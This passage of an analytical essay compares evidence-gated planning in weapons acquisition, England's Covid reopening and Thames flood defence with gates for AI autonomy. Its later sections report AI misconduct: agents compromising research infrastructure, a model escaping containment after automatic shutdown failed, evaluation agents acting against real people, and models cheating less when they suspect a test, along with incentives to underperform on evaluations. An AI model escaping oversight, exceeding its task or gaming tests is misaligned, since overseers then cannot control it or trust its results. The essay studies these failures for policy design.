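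To apply the method to a new space mission with a five-year schedule, a planner adds the median overrun from NASA's record, 34.8%. The result is about six years and nine months, which the mission has roughly an even chance of meeting. A planner who wants to be more certain has to add more. In 2004 the British government adopted this approach for the costs of large transport projects.

The correction removes bias but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave students a short computer assignment. Those given no special instructions expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recalling past assignments alone made little difference. Students who also described how this assignment might end up finishing at their usual time predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But they were too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic, and their individual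 predictions were still wrong by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the first group.

Flyvbjerg thinks the method also avoids deliberate optimism, because it uses the results of comparable projects instead of judgement. That seems too hopeful, since somebody still has to choose the projects, and a planner who wants an early date can choose fast ones. It would help if an outsider chose the projects before seeing the planner's estimate.

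The method is weakest where there are few comparable cases. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends it for work "broadly similar" to past projects, and Flyvbjerg accepts that comparable cases are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. For automated AI research, the choice of comparison can even reverse the correction. A planner who compares it with driverless cars would move the expected date years later, while one who compares it with AI's scores on mathematics tests might move it some years earlier.

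Safeguards have better precedents, because security upgrades, technical standards and monitoring equipment resemble things people have built before, usually late. Alexander's upper estimate for getting data-centre monitoring equipment ready was two years. If that work overran as much as the median NASA mission, it would take about 32 months.

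## Have plans that wait for evidence done better?

Better forecasts make a plan's dates more realistic, but a plan with date gates still moves to its next phase on the scheduled day, even if the conditions for it aren't met. A plan can instead wait for evidence, as California does with its permits for driverless cars. US officials buying weapons, ministers lifting Covid restrictions in England and engineers protecting London from floods have all tried some version of this. The results are fairly encouraging, though none of the three cases is a clean test.

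### Weapons and knowledge points

GAO has argued for decades that the Pentagon commits money to new weapons before it knows whether they will work. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) sets out three "knowledge points" at which a programme should show what it has learned before it goes further.

| Decision | What the programme should know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start development | The available technology, time and money match what the customer needs | Every critical technology has worked in a realistic environment |
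| Pass the design review, about midway | The design is stable | At least 90% of the engineering drawings are complete |
| Start production | The factory can meet its targets for cost, schedule and quality | Key manufacturing processes give consistent results |

Programmes that began development with mature technology did much better than those that began with immature technology. Their estimated development costs rose by 2.6%, compared with 32.3%, and their average delay was under one month, compared with over 20 months.

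Those cost figures give expensive programmes more weight. If every programme counts equally, development costs rose by 7% with mature technology and 56% without it, so the gap remains. The result for the cost of each finished weapon is less robust. The weighted increases were under 1% with mature technology and 30% without it. When every programme counts equally, even those that had waited for the evidence exceeded their planned cost per weapon by 21%, compared with 31% for the others.

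Programmes that met a stricter test also had smaller cost increases. The Pentagon's standard required only that a technology had worked in a "relevant" environment, which is a step short of a realistic one. About 32% of programmes met it, twice the share that met GAO's standard, and their development costs rose by 8.4%. That group includes the programmes that also met GAO's standard, so those that met only the Pentagon's must have averaged more than 8.4%.

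None of this proves that waiting caused the better results. An easy project is more likely to have mature technology at the start and less likely to overrun later. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* found that six programmes with extreme cost growth tended to be much larger and more complex than four with low growth. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a study of the Pentagon's 2008 portfolio, found a similar pattern. The programmes that appeared to be on track made up about 21% of the total but just under 9% of the money. They were also newer, so there had been less time for them to go wrong. The type of contract is a less likely explanation, since GAO found no clear relationship between contract types and results in 21 programmes.

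The comparison also leaves out any wait before development began. It measures delays against the timetable set at that point, so four years spent getting a technology ready first would not count, even though soldiers who need the weapon would have waited through them.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2022 looked at development practices in 27 programmes. Those that had finished 90% of their drawings by the design review had 49% less growth in unit cost and 46.1% less schedule growth. Those that had tested a complete prototype by then had 26.4% less cost growth and 31.4% less schedule growth, and those that reviewed the preliminary design early did similarly well. But programmes that tried out critical manufacturing processes on a pilot production line had larger delays than those that did not, and GAO could not explain why. With so few programmes and several practices tested,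 some of these correlations may be due to chance.

The evidence used at the gates is not always sound either. McKeon (2012), in *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems*, followed eight programmes through nine years of these assessments. Six had significant delays and cost overruns after their technologies had been rated mature. Some of the reported percentages of completed drawings were exact multiples of 10%, which suggests they were guesses. In many cases the percentage fell after reaching 98% or more, probably because engineers had redesigned something or released drawings too early. Drawings also don't show the state of the software, which is often among the riskiest parts of a modern weapon.

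A bigger problem is that the Pentagon rarely enforced the gates. It wrote a knowledge-based approach into its policy in May 2003, yet of the programmes assessed in 2007, only 16% had begun development with fully mature technology. A third still lacked it when the decision was made to start production.

GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) shows that the problem persists. Major programmes now expect to take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, excluding six that have no new delivery date. Eight others postponed tests or reviews that have to come before delivery but did not postpone delivery by a similar amount. This compressed their remaining schedules, and GAO expects further delays.

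The Pentagon also has a fast track, on which programmes are meant to finish within five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology when they joined, and many of those are now struggling to get it ready in time. The F-15EX fighter joined with mature technology and reached full production within five years, but it was a relatively easy case because it is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

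GAO's advice has changed since 2007. It still wants programmes to start with mature technology, and in 2026 it recommended that fast-track programmes either do so or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed. But GAO now criticises long, staged development towards requirements fixed years earlier, because the weapon may be obsolete by the time it is finished. It prefers the approach of successful companies, which deliver a basic version quickly, learn from its users and leave unready technologies for a later version. Smaller steps make each gate easier to judge, and less is lost when a programme fails one.

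### England's way out of lockdown

On 22 February 2021 the British government published a plan for lifting England's Covid restrictions in four steps. Ministers promised to follow "data, not dates", but the plan had both. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response − Spring 2021* (2021) made each step depend on four tests:

- The vaccination programme was continuing successfully.
- Vaccines were sufficiently effective at reducing hospital admissions and deaths.
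- Infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that the National Health Service (NHS) could not sustain.
- New variants had not fundamentally changed the assessment of the risks.

Each step also had an earliest date. The first began on 8 March, when schools reopened, and the others could begin no earlier than 12 April, 17 May and 21 June. The dates were five weeks apart because the effects of each step took about four weeks to show up in the data, and the government wanted to give people and businesses a week's notice of the next.

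The spacing let ministers see the effect of one step before they took the next. If they had reopened shops and restaurants two weeks apart, they could not have known which reopening had caused a rise in infections. But the spacing did not prevent damage from a bad step. If infections had doubled every ten days after a mistaken reopening, they would have risen about sevenfold by the time the mistake became clear four weeks later.

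The second and third steps took place on their earliest dates. By June, however, the Delta variant, which spread more easily, was dominant, and hospital admissions were rising. On 14 June, a week before restrictions were due to end, Prime Minister Boris Johnson postponed the final step by four weeks to 19 July. This gave the NHS time to vaccinate more people, and by the new date about two thirds of adults had had both doses. The slip rate for the final step was 0.25, since its date moved four weeks in the 16 weeks after the plan was published.

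The step then went ahead on 19 July. For the rest of 2021, the number of Covid patients in hospital in England stayed far below the January peak of over 34,000. England avoided another lockdown, which was one of the plan's stated aims. By contrast, the country's second lockdown had ended on a date fixed in law, 2 December 2020, and a third began about five weeks later. The tests do not account for all of this difference, because in December 2020 hardly anyone had been vaccinated and the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading.

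### Tests without numbers

The tests' obvious weakness was that none of them contained a number. Nobody outside government could work out whether infection rates "risked" a surge, or what counted as "sufficiently effective". In March, a House of Commons committee on public administration had pressed ministers to explain the data behind their decisions. Without thresholds, critics could suspect that ministers had decided first and consulted the tests afterwards.

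Ministers had good reasons for preferring to judge the indicators together. The UK Government's *Roadmap Reviews* (2021) acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far vaccines reduced transmission. A fixed limit on infections set in February would also have been too strict by July, because vaccination had greatly reduced the chance that an infected person would need a hospital bed. The United Kingdom reported about 7,700 cases on 14 June, when Johnson postponed the last step, and almost 40,000 on 19 July, when it went ahead.

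However, the government could have set a numerical test that was not based on infections. It could have published a limit for expected hospital admissions and the method for estimating them, then updated the estimate as evidence on vaccines came in. Outsiders could then have disputed the estimate without guessing what the test was.

The dates were easy to remember. Newspapers called 21 June "Freedom Day", and couples and nightclub owners made plans for it, although the UK Government had described the dates as "wholly contingent on the data". Conservative MPs who wanted a faster reopening complained that the data could delay a step but never bring one forward. They were right, because each date was the earliest on which a step could happen.

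Johnson himself called the new date, 19 July, a "terminus date", which made it sound like a final deadline. In July he also argued that if the country could not reopen in summer, with schools about to close for the holidays, it was hard to see when it could. This was sensible, since reopening in autumn might have been more dangerous. But the argument was based on the time of year, and it made a further delay much harder.

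The UK Government handled foreign holidays more cautiously. They could resume no earlier than 17 May, but in April the government would not confirm the date and advised people not to book. It planned to sort countries into green, amber and red lists and move them between lists as the data changed. Portugal was on the first green list in May and lost its place in early June. Travellers were furious, but the government could reverse its decision, as California did with Cruise.

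### The Thames and the rising sea

Flood planners, unlike ministers in a pandemic, have decades in which to act, but they do not know how fast the sea will rise. They may waste billions if they build a huge barrier now, but if they build one that is too small, a later generation may have to demolish it and start again.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for such problems in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) and illustrate it with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners begin with an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of a flood below one in 1,000. For each possible action, they work out the conditions in which it would stop meeting that objective. A river wall, for example, might be good enough until the sea has risen by 60 cm. They then use several climate scenarios to estimate when the sea could rise that far, which gives the wall a range of "sell-by"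 dates.

Planners then draw the options as a map that looks like a metro plan. Each line is an action and ends where that action stops working, and interchanges show which other actions are still available at that point. Planners choose a route, take the first actions on it, and avoid anything that would close off the other routes. They also decide what to monitor and which readings should trigger the next action.

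The trigger has to come well before the wall stops working, because a replacement takes time to build. If the wall is adequate up to a rise of *L*, the sea rises at a rate *r* and a replacement takes *T* years, work has to start when the rise reaches *L* − *rT*. For example, if the limit is 60 cm, the sea is rising by 8 mm a year and a new barrier takes 15 years, work has to start at 48 cm. If the sea then speeds up to 16 mm a year, it rises the remaining 12 cm in seven and a half years, when the barrier is only half finished. Planners who allowed for the faster rate would start at 36 cm, but if the sea never sped up, they would have started 15 years earlier than necessary.

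London's plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works in much the same way. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. The plan prepares for a sea level rise of about 90 cm by 2100 but includes options for a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of flood defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. It reviews the whole plan every ten years and recalculates the dates.

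The first full review, which led to an updated plan in 2023, brought forward the deadline for raising river defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls would let the barrier stay open on more high tides, leaving more time for maintenance and making a failure less likely. The updated plan also calls for a decision by 2040 on how to protect London at the end of the century, with the chosen scheme in operation by 2070.

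The 2065 date moved 15 years earlier in a little over ten years, a slip rate of about −1.4. That rate would be alarming for a roadmap with two years left, but here planners still had 27 years to raise the walls. The method seems to have worked as intended, since planners noticed they had less time than they thought while they could still act. But the review relied on new climate projections as well as measurements, so the plan does not simply wait for the sea to rise. It is also much too early to know whether London will be safe in 2080.

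### Will the signal come in time?

Natural variation can hide a change for years. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier winter, and hardly at all in the next. Of those 50 closures, 41 were to help with high river flows after exceptionally heavy rain, but someone watching only the total might have concluded that the sea was rising dangerously fast.

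Sea level is steadier but still noisy. If its yearly average varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 30 mm, the standard error of a trend calculated from *n* years of data is about 30 × √(12/*n*³) mm a year, which is 3.3 mm after ten years and 1.2 mm after 20. A change in the trend from 4 to 8 mm a year would be hard to distinguish from chance after ten years but fairly clear after 20. Detecting it would take longer in practice, because real sea levels often stay high or low for several years in a row.

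In *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise* (2014), Haigh and colleagues artificially extended tide records to 2100 and checked when standard methods would first detect an acceleration. They concluded that the best way to detect one early is to understand the natural variation and remove it from the records. Better analysis can therefore give earlier warning than collecting more measurements of the same kind.

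A low trigger causes false alarms, and a high one may come too late. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) proposes comparing the results of different trigger values before choosing one. That makes sense, because the right trigger depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. For London, a false alarm means raising some walls too soon, while acting too late could mean a flooded city.

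In 2018 Haasnoot and two colleagues proposed judging signals by whether they are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution that can act on them. England's tests were well connected to ministers, who could act within days, but were less easily measured.

### What carries over to AI

| | US weapons | Covid in England | Thames floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Working technology, drawings, factory processes | Vaccinations, infections, hospital admissions, variants | Sea level, river flow, barrier closures, condition of defences |
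| Speed of change | Years | Days to weeks | Decades |
| Who judges | Pentagon officials, with GAO reporting to Congress | Ministers, advised by scientists | The Environment Agency |
| Cost of waiting | Late weapons | Lost income, schooling and mental health | Small at first, then a growing risk of floods |

England's rule for spacing its steps applies well to AI agents. After giving an agent more freedom, a company should wait long enough for any resulting mistakes to show up before giving it more. If suppliers usually take 60 days to notice a wrong payment, a company that expands its invoice agent's powers every 30 days will usually do so before it learns of mistakes from the previous expansion. The rule is less useful for rare failures, which may take years to appear, or for a system that behaves well only while people are checking.

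Measurement carries over less well from sea levels to AI. A tide gauge measures the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1926, but tests for AI systems become too easy within a year or two. AI systems may also detect that they are being tested. The closest parallel is probably the rating of technology maturity in weapons programmes, which depends on expert judgement, and a programme can pass and still fail later. AI developers' capability thresholds have the same problem.

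AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own systems and profit when a gate opens, whereas in England the people who counted hospital patients were separate from those who wanted to open nightclubs. Weapons programmes have a conflict of interest similar to that of AI companies. GAO can at least inspect these programmes and publish its findings, but it cannot stop them, and officials have ignored its advice for years. An AI auditor with no power to keep a gate closed could be ignored in the same way.

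The cost of waiting differs too. Ministers had a strong reason to end lockdown because it was so expensive. The British economy shrank by 9.9% in 2020, and the number of employees on payrolls fell by 828,000 between February and December. But England was not competing with other countries to reopen first. An AI company that waits may lose customers to one that does not, so it is under pressure to treat weak evidence as good enough.

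Doing nothing also has opposite effects under the English and Thames plans. If ministers had done nothing in June 2021, most of the remaining restrictions would have stayed in place until they acted or the law expired. If the Environment Agency does nothing, the sea keeps rising and London becomes less safe. AI involves both situations. Giving an agent more freedom is like reopening a nightclub, and it can wait for good evidence. Building safeguards is more like raising the river walls, because capabilities keep improving and the risk grows while a government waits for proof of danger.

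The Thames method, applied to AI, shows how early that work has to start. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and has to be ready when AI systems can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 5.5 months, it grows about 21-fold in two years, so work must start when they can complete eight-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold, and work must start at about two and a half hours. Kokotajlo's April 2026 update changed the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, so a planner waiting for the eight-hour mark would have learned that work needed to start more than six months before AI reached it.

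London's planners deal with long lead times partly by preparing early, for example by reserving land for future defences. Governments and AI companies could do the same by designing monitoring equipment, training inspectors and drafting rules before they know whether they will need them. If that cut the remaining work from two years to eight months, even at the faster rate they could wait to start it until AI systems managed tasks of about 42 hours. They would have much better evidence by then, and most of the money would still be unspent if the danger turned out to be further away.

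## Can tests of AI systems decide when autonomy grows?

AI developers have had evidence gates since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, says that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. These gates sometimes close, but more because of accidents than tests.

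### How a framework works

Under a framework, the developer names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one of the more demanding tests. Novices carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. If the increase is large, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft of the model. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and in some cases the board has to approve the company's risk assessment.

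Simpler tests use problems that are easier than the dangerous task. If a model fails them, it presumably cannot do the dangerous task either, and the developer can release it with the usual safeguards. The test is inconclusive if the model solves them, because it might still fail at the harder task. This happens with more models as they improve, so the developer needs a rule for handling inconclusive results.

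### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At first, the only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the capability thresholds without equivalent ones. The commitment therefore depended on what other companies did, although many readers took it to be unconditional.

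Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had passed the threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. That was the right response to an inconclusive test, and it was practical because the safeguards were ready. The decision would have been harder if the safeguards had not yet existed.

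By early 2026 Anthropic had found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. On 24 February it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the commitment to pause.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the exception applies | No commitment to pause |
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that can fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
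| What Anthropic must do at that threshold | Make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In place | Still in place |

The changes in the second and third rows matter most for autonomy. Anthropic used to have a lower and a higher research threshold, and the new policy keeps only the higher one. Crossing it now obliges the company only to work towards goals that it calls "no hard commitments", so the threshold cannot stop anything.

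The new threshold is also hard to judge. Compressing two years into one means doubling the pace of progress, and the margin of error in METR's November estimate for Anthropic included values both below and above a doubling. The comparison is loose, because METR used Anthropic's own recent pace as its baseline. Still, a routine pre-release test is unlikely to give a clearer answer than METR's long study.

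### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Anthropic mainly argued for changing its policy on the grounds that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

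The argument about incentives is more convincing, and it applies to any gate whose owner judges the evidence. Removing the consequence is one way to fix the problem, but Anthropic could also have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic replied that there were no well-established organisations to do broad outside review. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to work with such organisations would have helped to create them.

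Their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", and they still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after reading it more closely. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. These reports explain why the company went ahead with a model, and they cover models used internally if they pose significant extra risks.

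Critics have complained that Anthropic let people believe the old commitment was firmer than it was. Others think it was firm and that the company now plays this down. Both groups have less reason to rely on the new promises. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will treat the change as permission to weaken their own. If a leading company had paused work because it judged its own model too dangerous, governments would have found that harder to ignore than a report.

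The argument from competition weakened somewhat on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment research. The new policy did not require this, and Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to match it. A company can evidently stop alone for six weeks without falling too far behind. But the old policy might have required a much longer stop, and nobody knows whether Anthropic could have stayed competitive through that.

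### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has restricted its own work several times since July 2026.

| Date | What prompted it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Agents had compromised its research infrastructure | Temporarily shut down a service it used for training |
| 7 August | Early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Restricted work on Astra |
| 18 August (announced) | A July incident involving another company, and the evidence about Astra | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
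| 20 September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Paused training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October |

Only the evidence about Astra concerned a threshold in OpenAI's framework. Astra was still an upcoming model when the company acted, according to OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Acting early makes sense for hacking ability because a model that can hack can do damage during a test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as promising that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the industry worked on shared standards.

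The restrictions on Astra did not slow the company much overall, because other classes of model took up about 85% of the computing power freed in the first week. If Astra's training experiments had been using 100 units, about 59 became free and other models used 50 of them, so total use fell by only nine. That result is reasonable if the danger came from Astra alone, but poor if the restrictions were meant to give safety work time to catch up.

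OpenAI's September pause in training lasted eleven days. Three days before the model escape that led to it, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

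OpenAI made the restart depend on validating its fixes and finishing further adversarial testing, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. It would not restart the model involved and planned to train a new one from the start. In November OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, research jobs now run without internet access, and a halt order stops a model's output within 35 seconds.

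In August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, outside the scope of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made these changes and could resume most of its work. If tests of dangerous abilities are used to decide when autonomy grows, the tests therefore need safeguards too.

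These pauses are encouraging because they cost money and no law seems to have required them. But most of them came only after an accident, which is a harmful way to learn that a system is unsafe. OpenAI also judged for itself when its fixes were good enough.

### Why scores are hard to use

Elimination tests work only while models fail them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on its risk, and that few benchmarks can still establish such a limit. A score of 97% on a hard test shows that a model is very capable, but not where its abilities end. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

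The essay suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Such a test is much harder to saturate, but nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so a model's failure is weak evidence of what else it can do. A problem also can't be reused once it has been solved.

Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by giving it better tools, instructions and surrounding software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast that agents in early 2026 would score 54% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with the best available methods. Whether a model reached a 70% threshold would then depend on how hard the testers tried. A company that hopes to stay below a threshold has a reason to make little effort, and once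 the model is on sale, customers will work harder than the testers did to draw out its abilities.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, concluded in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expected them to play. It was discussing "if-then commitments", which resemble Buterin's triggers because a company or government promises to act if a model reaches a certain ability. These commitments fail if tests can't show when a model has reached that ability.

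Companies run most of the tests on their own models, and Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". That may be starting to change. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Access to unreleased models will matter a great deal, because evaluators who test only released models miss the systems most able to speed up AI research. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's combined capability measure, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

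### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts behaviour in real use only if the model acts the same way in both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

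Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In November a researcher writing as peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. A company that allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs would have passed Fable 5.2 if the test included the line and failed it otherwise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days.

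Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one.

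The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's extra line revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour. A model that guesses a test's purpose correctly can aim for a good result, while one that guesses wrongly may do badly for reasons unrelated to safety. A company therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour. It has to measure the gap between them for each model, which OpenAI has begun to do.

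### Which number should slow AI down?

Several laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models need extra oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is an attractive trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts, and the figure stays the same even if a model detects that it is being tested.

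Training compute has become a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms accounted for much of the progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 since June, although the company expects this to affect it more than most of its competitors.

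A lower computing threshold would help for a while. But if algorithms became six times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^25 in about 15 months, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again. A threshold for single training runs also leaves out the computing power that companies use for experiments.

On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. This evidence gate includes both predictions because it ties the growth of capability to the readiness of safeguards. Loss also covers a wide range of abilities in one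 number, and companies can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may make a model more dangerous.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a weak basis for a limit, mainly because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's older models, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), illustrate this. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

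| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate. A company could make its loss look worse by changing the last part of pretraining, at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. He argues that it could lower its capability score only by selling a worse product or lying. He is right about loss but too confident about capability scores, since a company could also get a low score by testing its model with poor tools and selling it with good ones.

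His last objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Flawed rewards in training can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated alignment tests of four recent models, the larger the model, the less misaligned behaviour it showed, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. The same model cheated far less once it knew what a task measured.

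There is also a serious argument for OpenAI's side, which is that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, leaving less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining will improve the monitors too. Which effect is larger is an open question, and AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing loss but points out that companies measure it on different data and divide text into units differently, so one number cannot serve as a limit for all of them. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. People who set a limit in advance therefore do not know what a model just below it will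 be able to do.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index for fully trained models, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people still are. Outside evaluators would check the results. He also supports Amodei's idea that a company should keep a new frontier model out of its AI research for some days after training, to give people time to test it.

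A mix of measures is better than any single one because a company would have to manipulate several at once. But a capability index is built from benchmarks, so it will hit the same ceiling they do unless someone keeps adding harder ones. More measures also give a company more room to argue about which of them counts, so it would need to decide beforehand whether one bad result is enough to block an increase in autonomy.

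In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring how a company uses all its computing power instead of how capable its models are. In their example, pacing cuts the share used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. This measure would have detected the shift in August, when other models took up most of the computing power that the Astra restrictions had freed. They think a simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The measure could show that a company had slowed down, but not whether its next model was safe.

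### Capable, or trustworthy?

Tests used to decide when an AI system gets more autonomy have to assess both what it can do, including anything dangerous, and whether it will behave well when nobody approves each step. Both matter because a very capable agent may be untrustworthy, and a well-meaning one may make too many mistakes to be left alone.

Tests measure capability much better than trustworthiness. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, whatever doubts there are about the test. The main uncertainty is about failures, because a model that fails may have had poor tools or may have held back. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because even a thousand tests don't show what a system will do in a situation that none of them covered.

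Suppose the invoice agent from earlier needs two corrections in 2,000 reviewed payments, which is just enough to pass. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Over 100,000 payments a year, that would mean up to about 300 mistakes, which the company could probably tolerate. A rare and disastrous act, such as sending the whole balance to a stranger, is much harder to rule out. If it never happens in *n* payments, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 2,000 payments without a disaster, the company can be confident only that the rate is below about one in 670. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million payments without a disaster.

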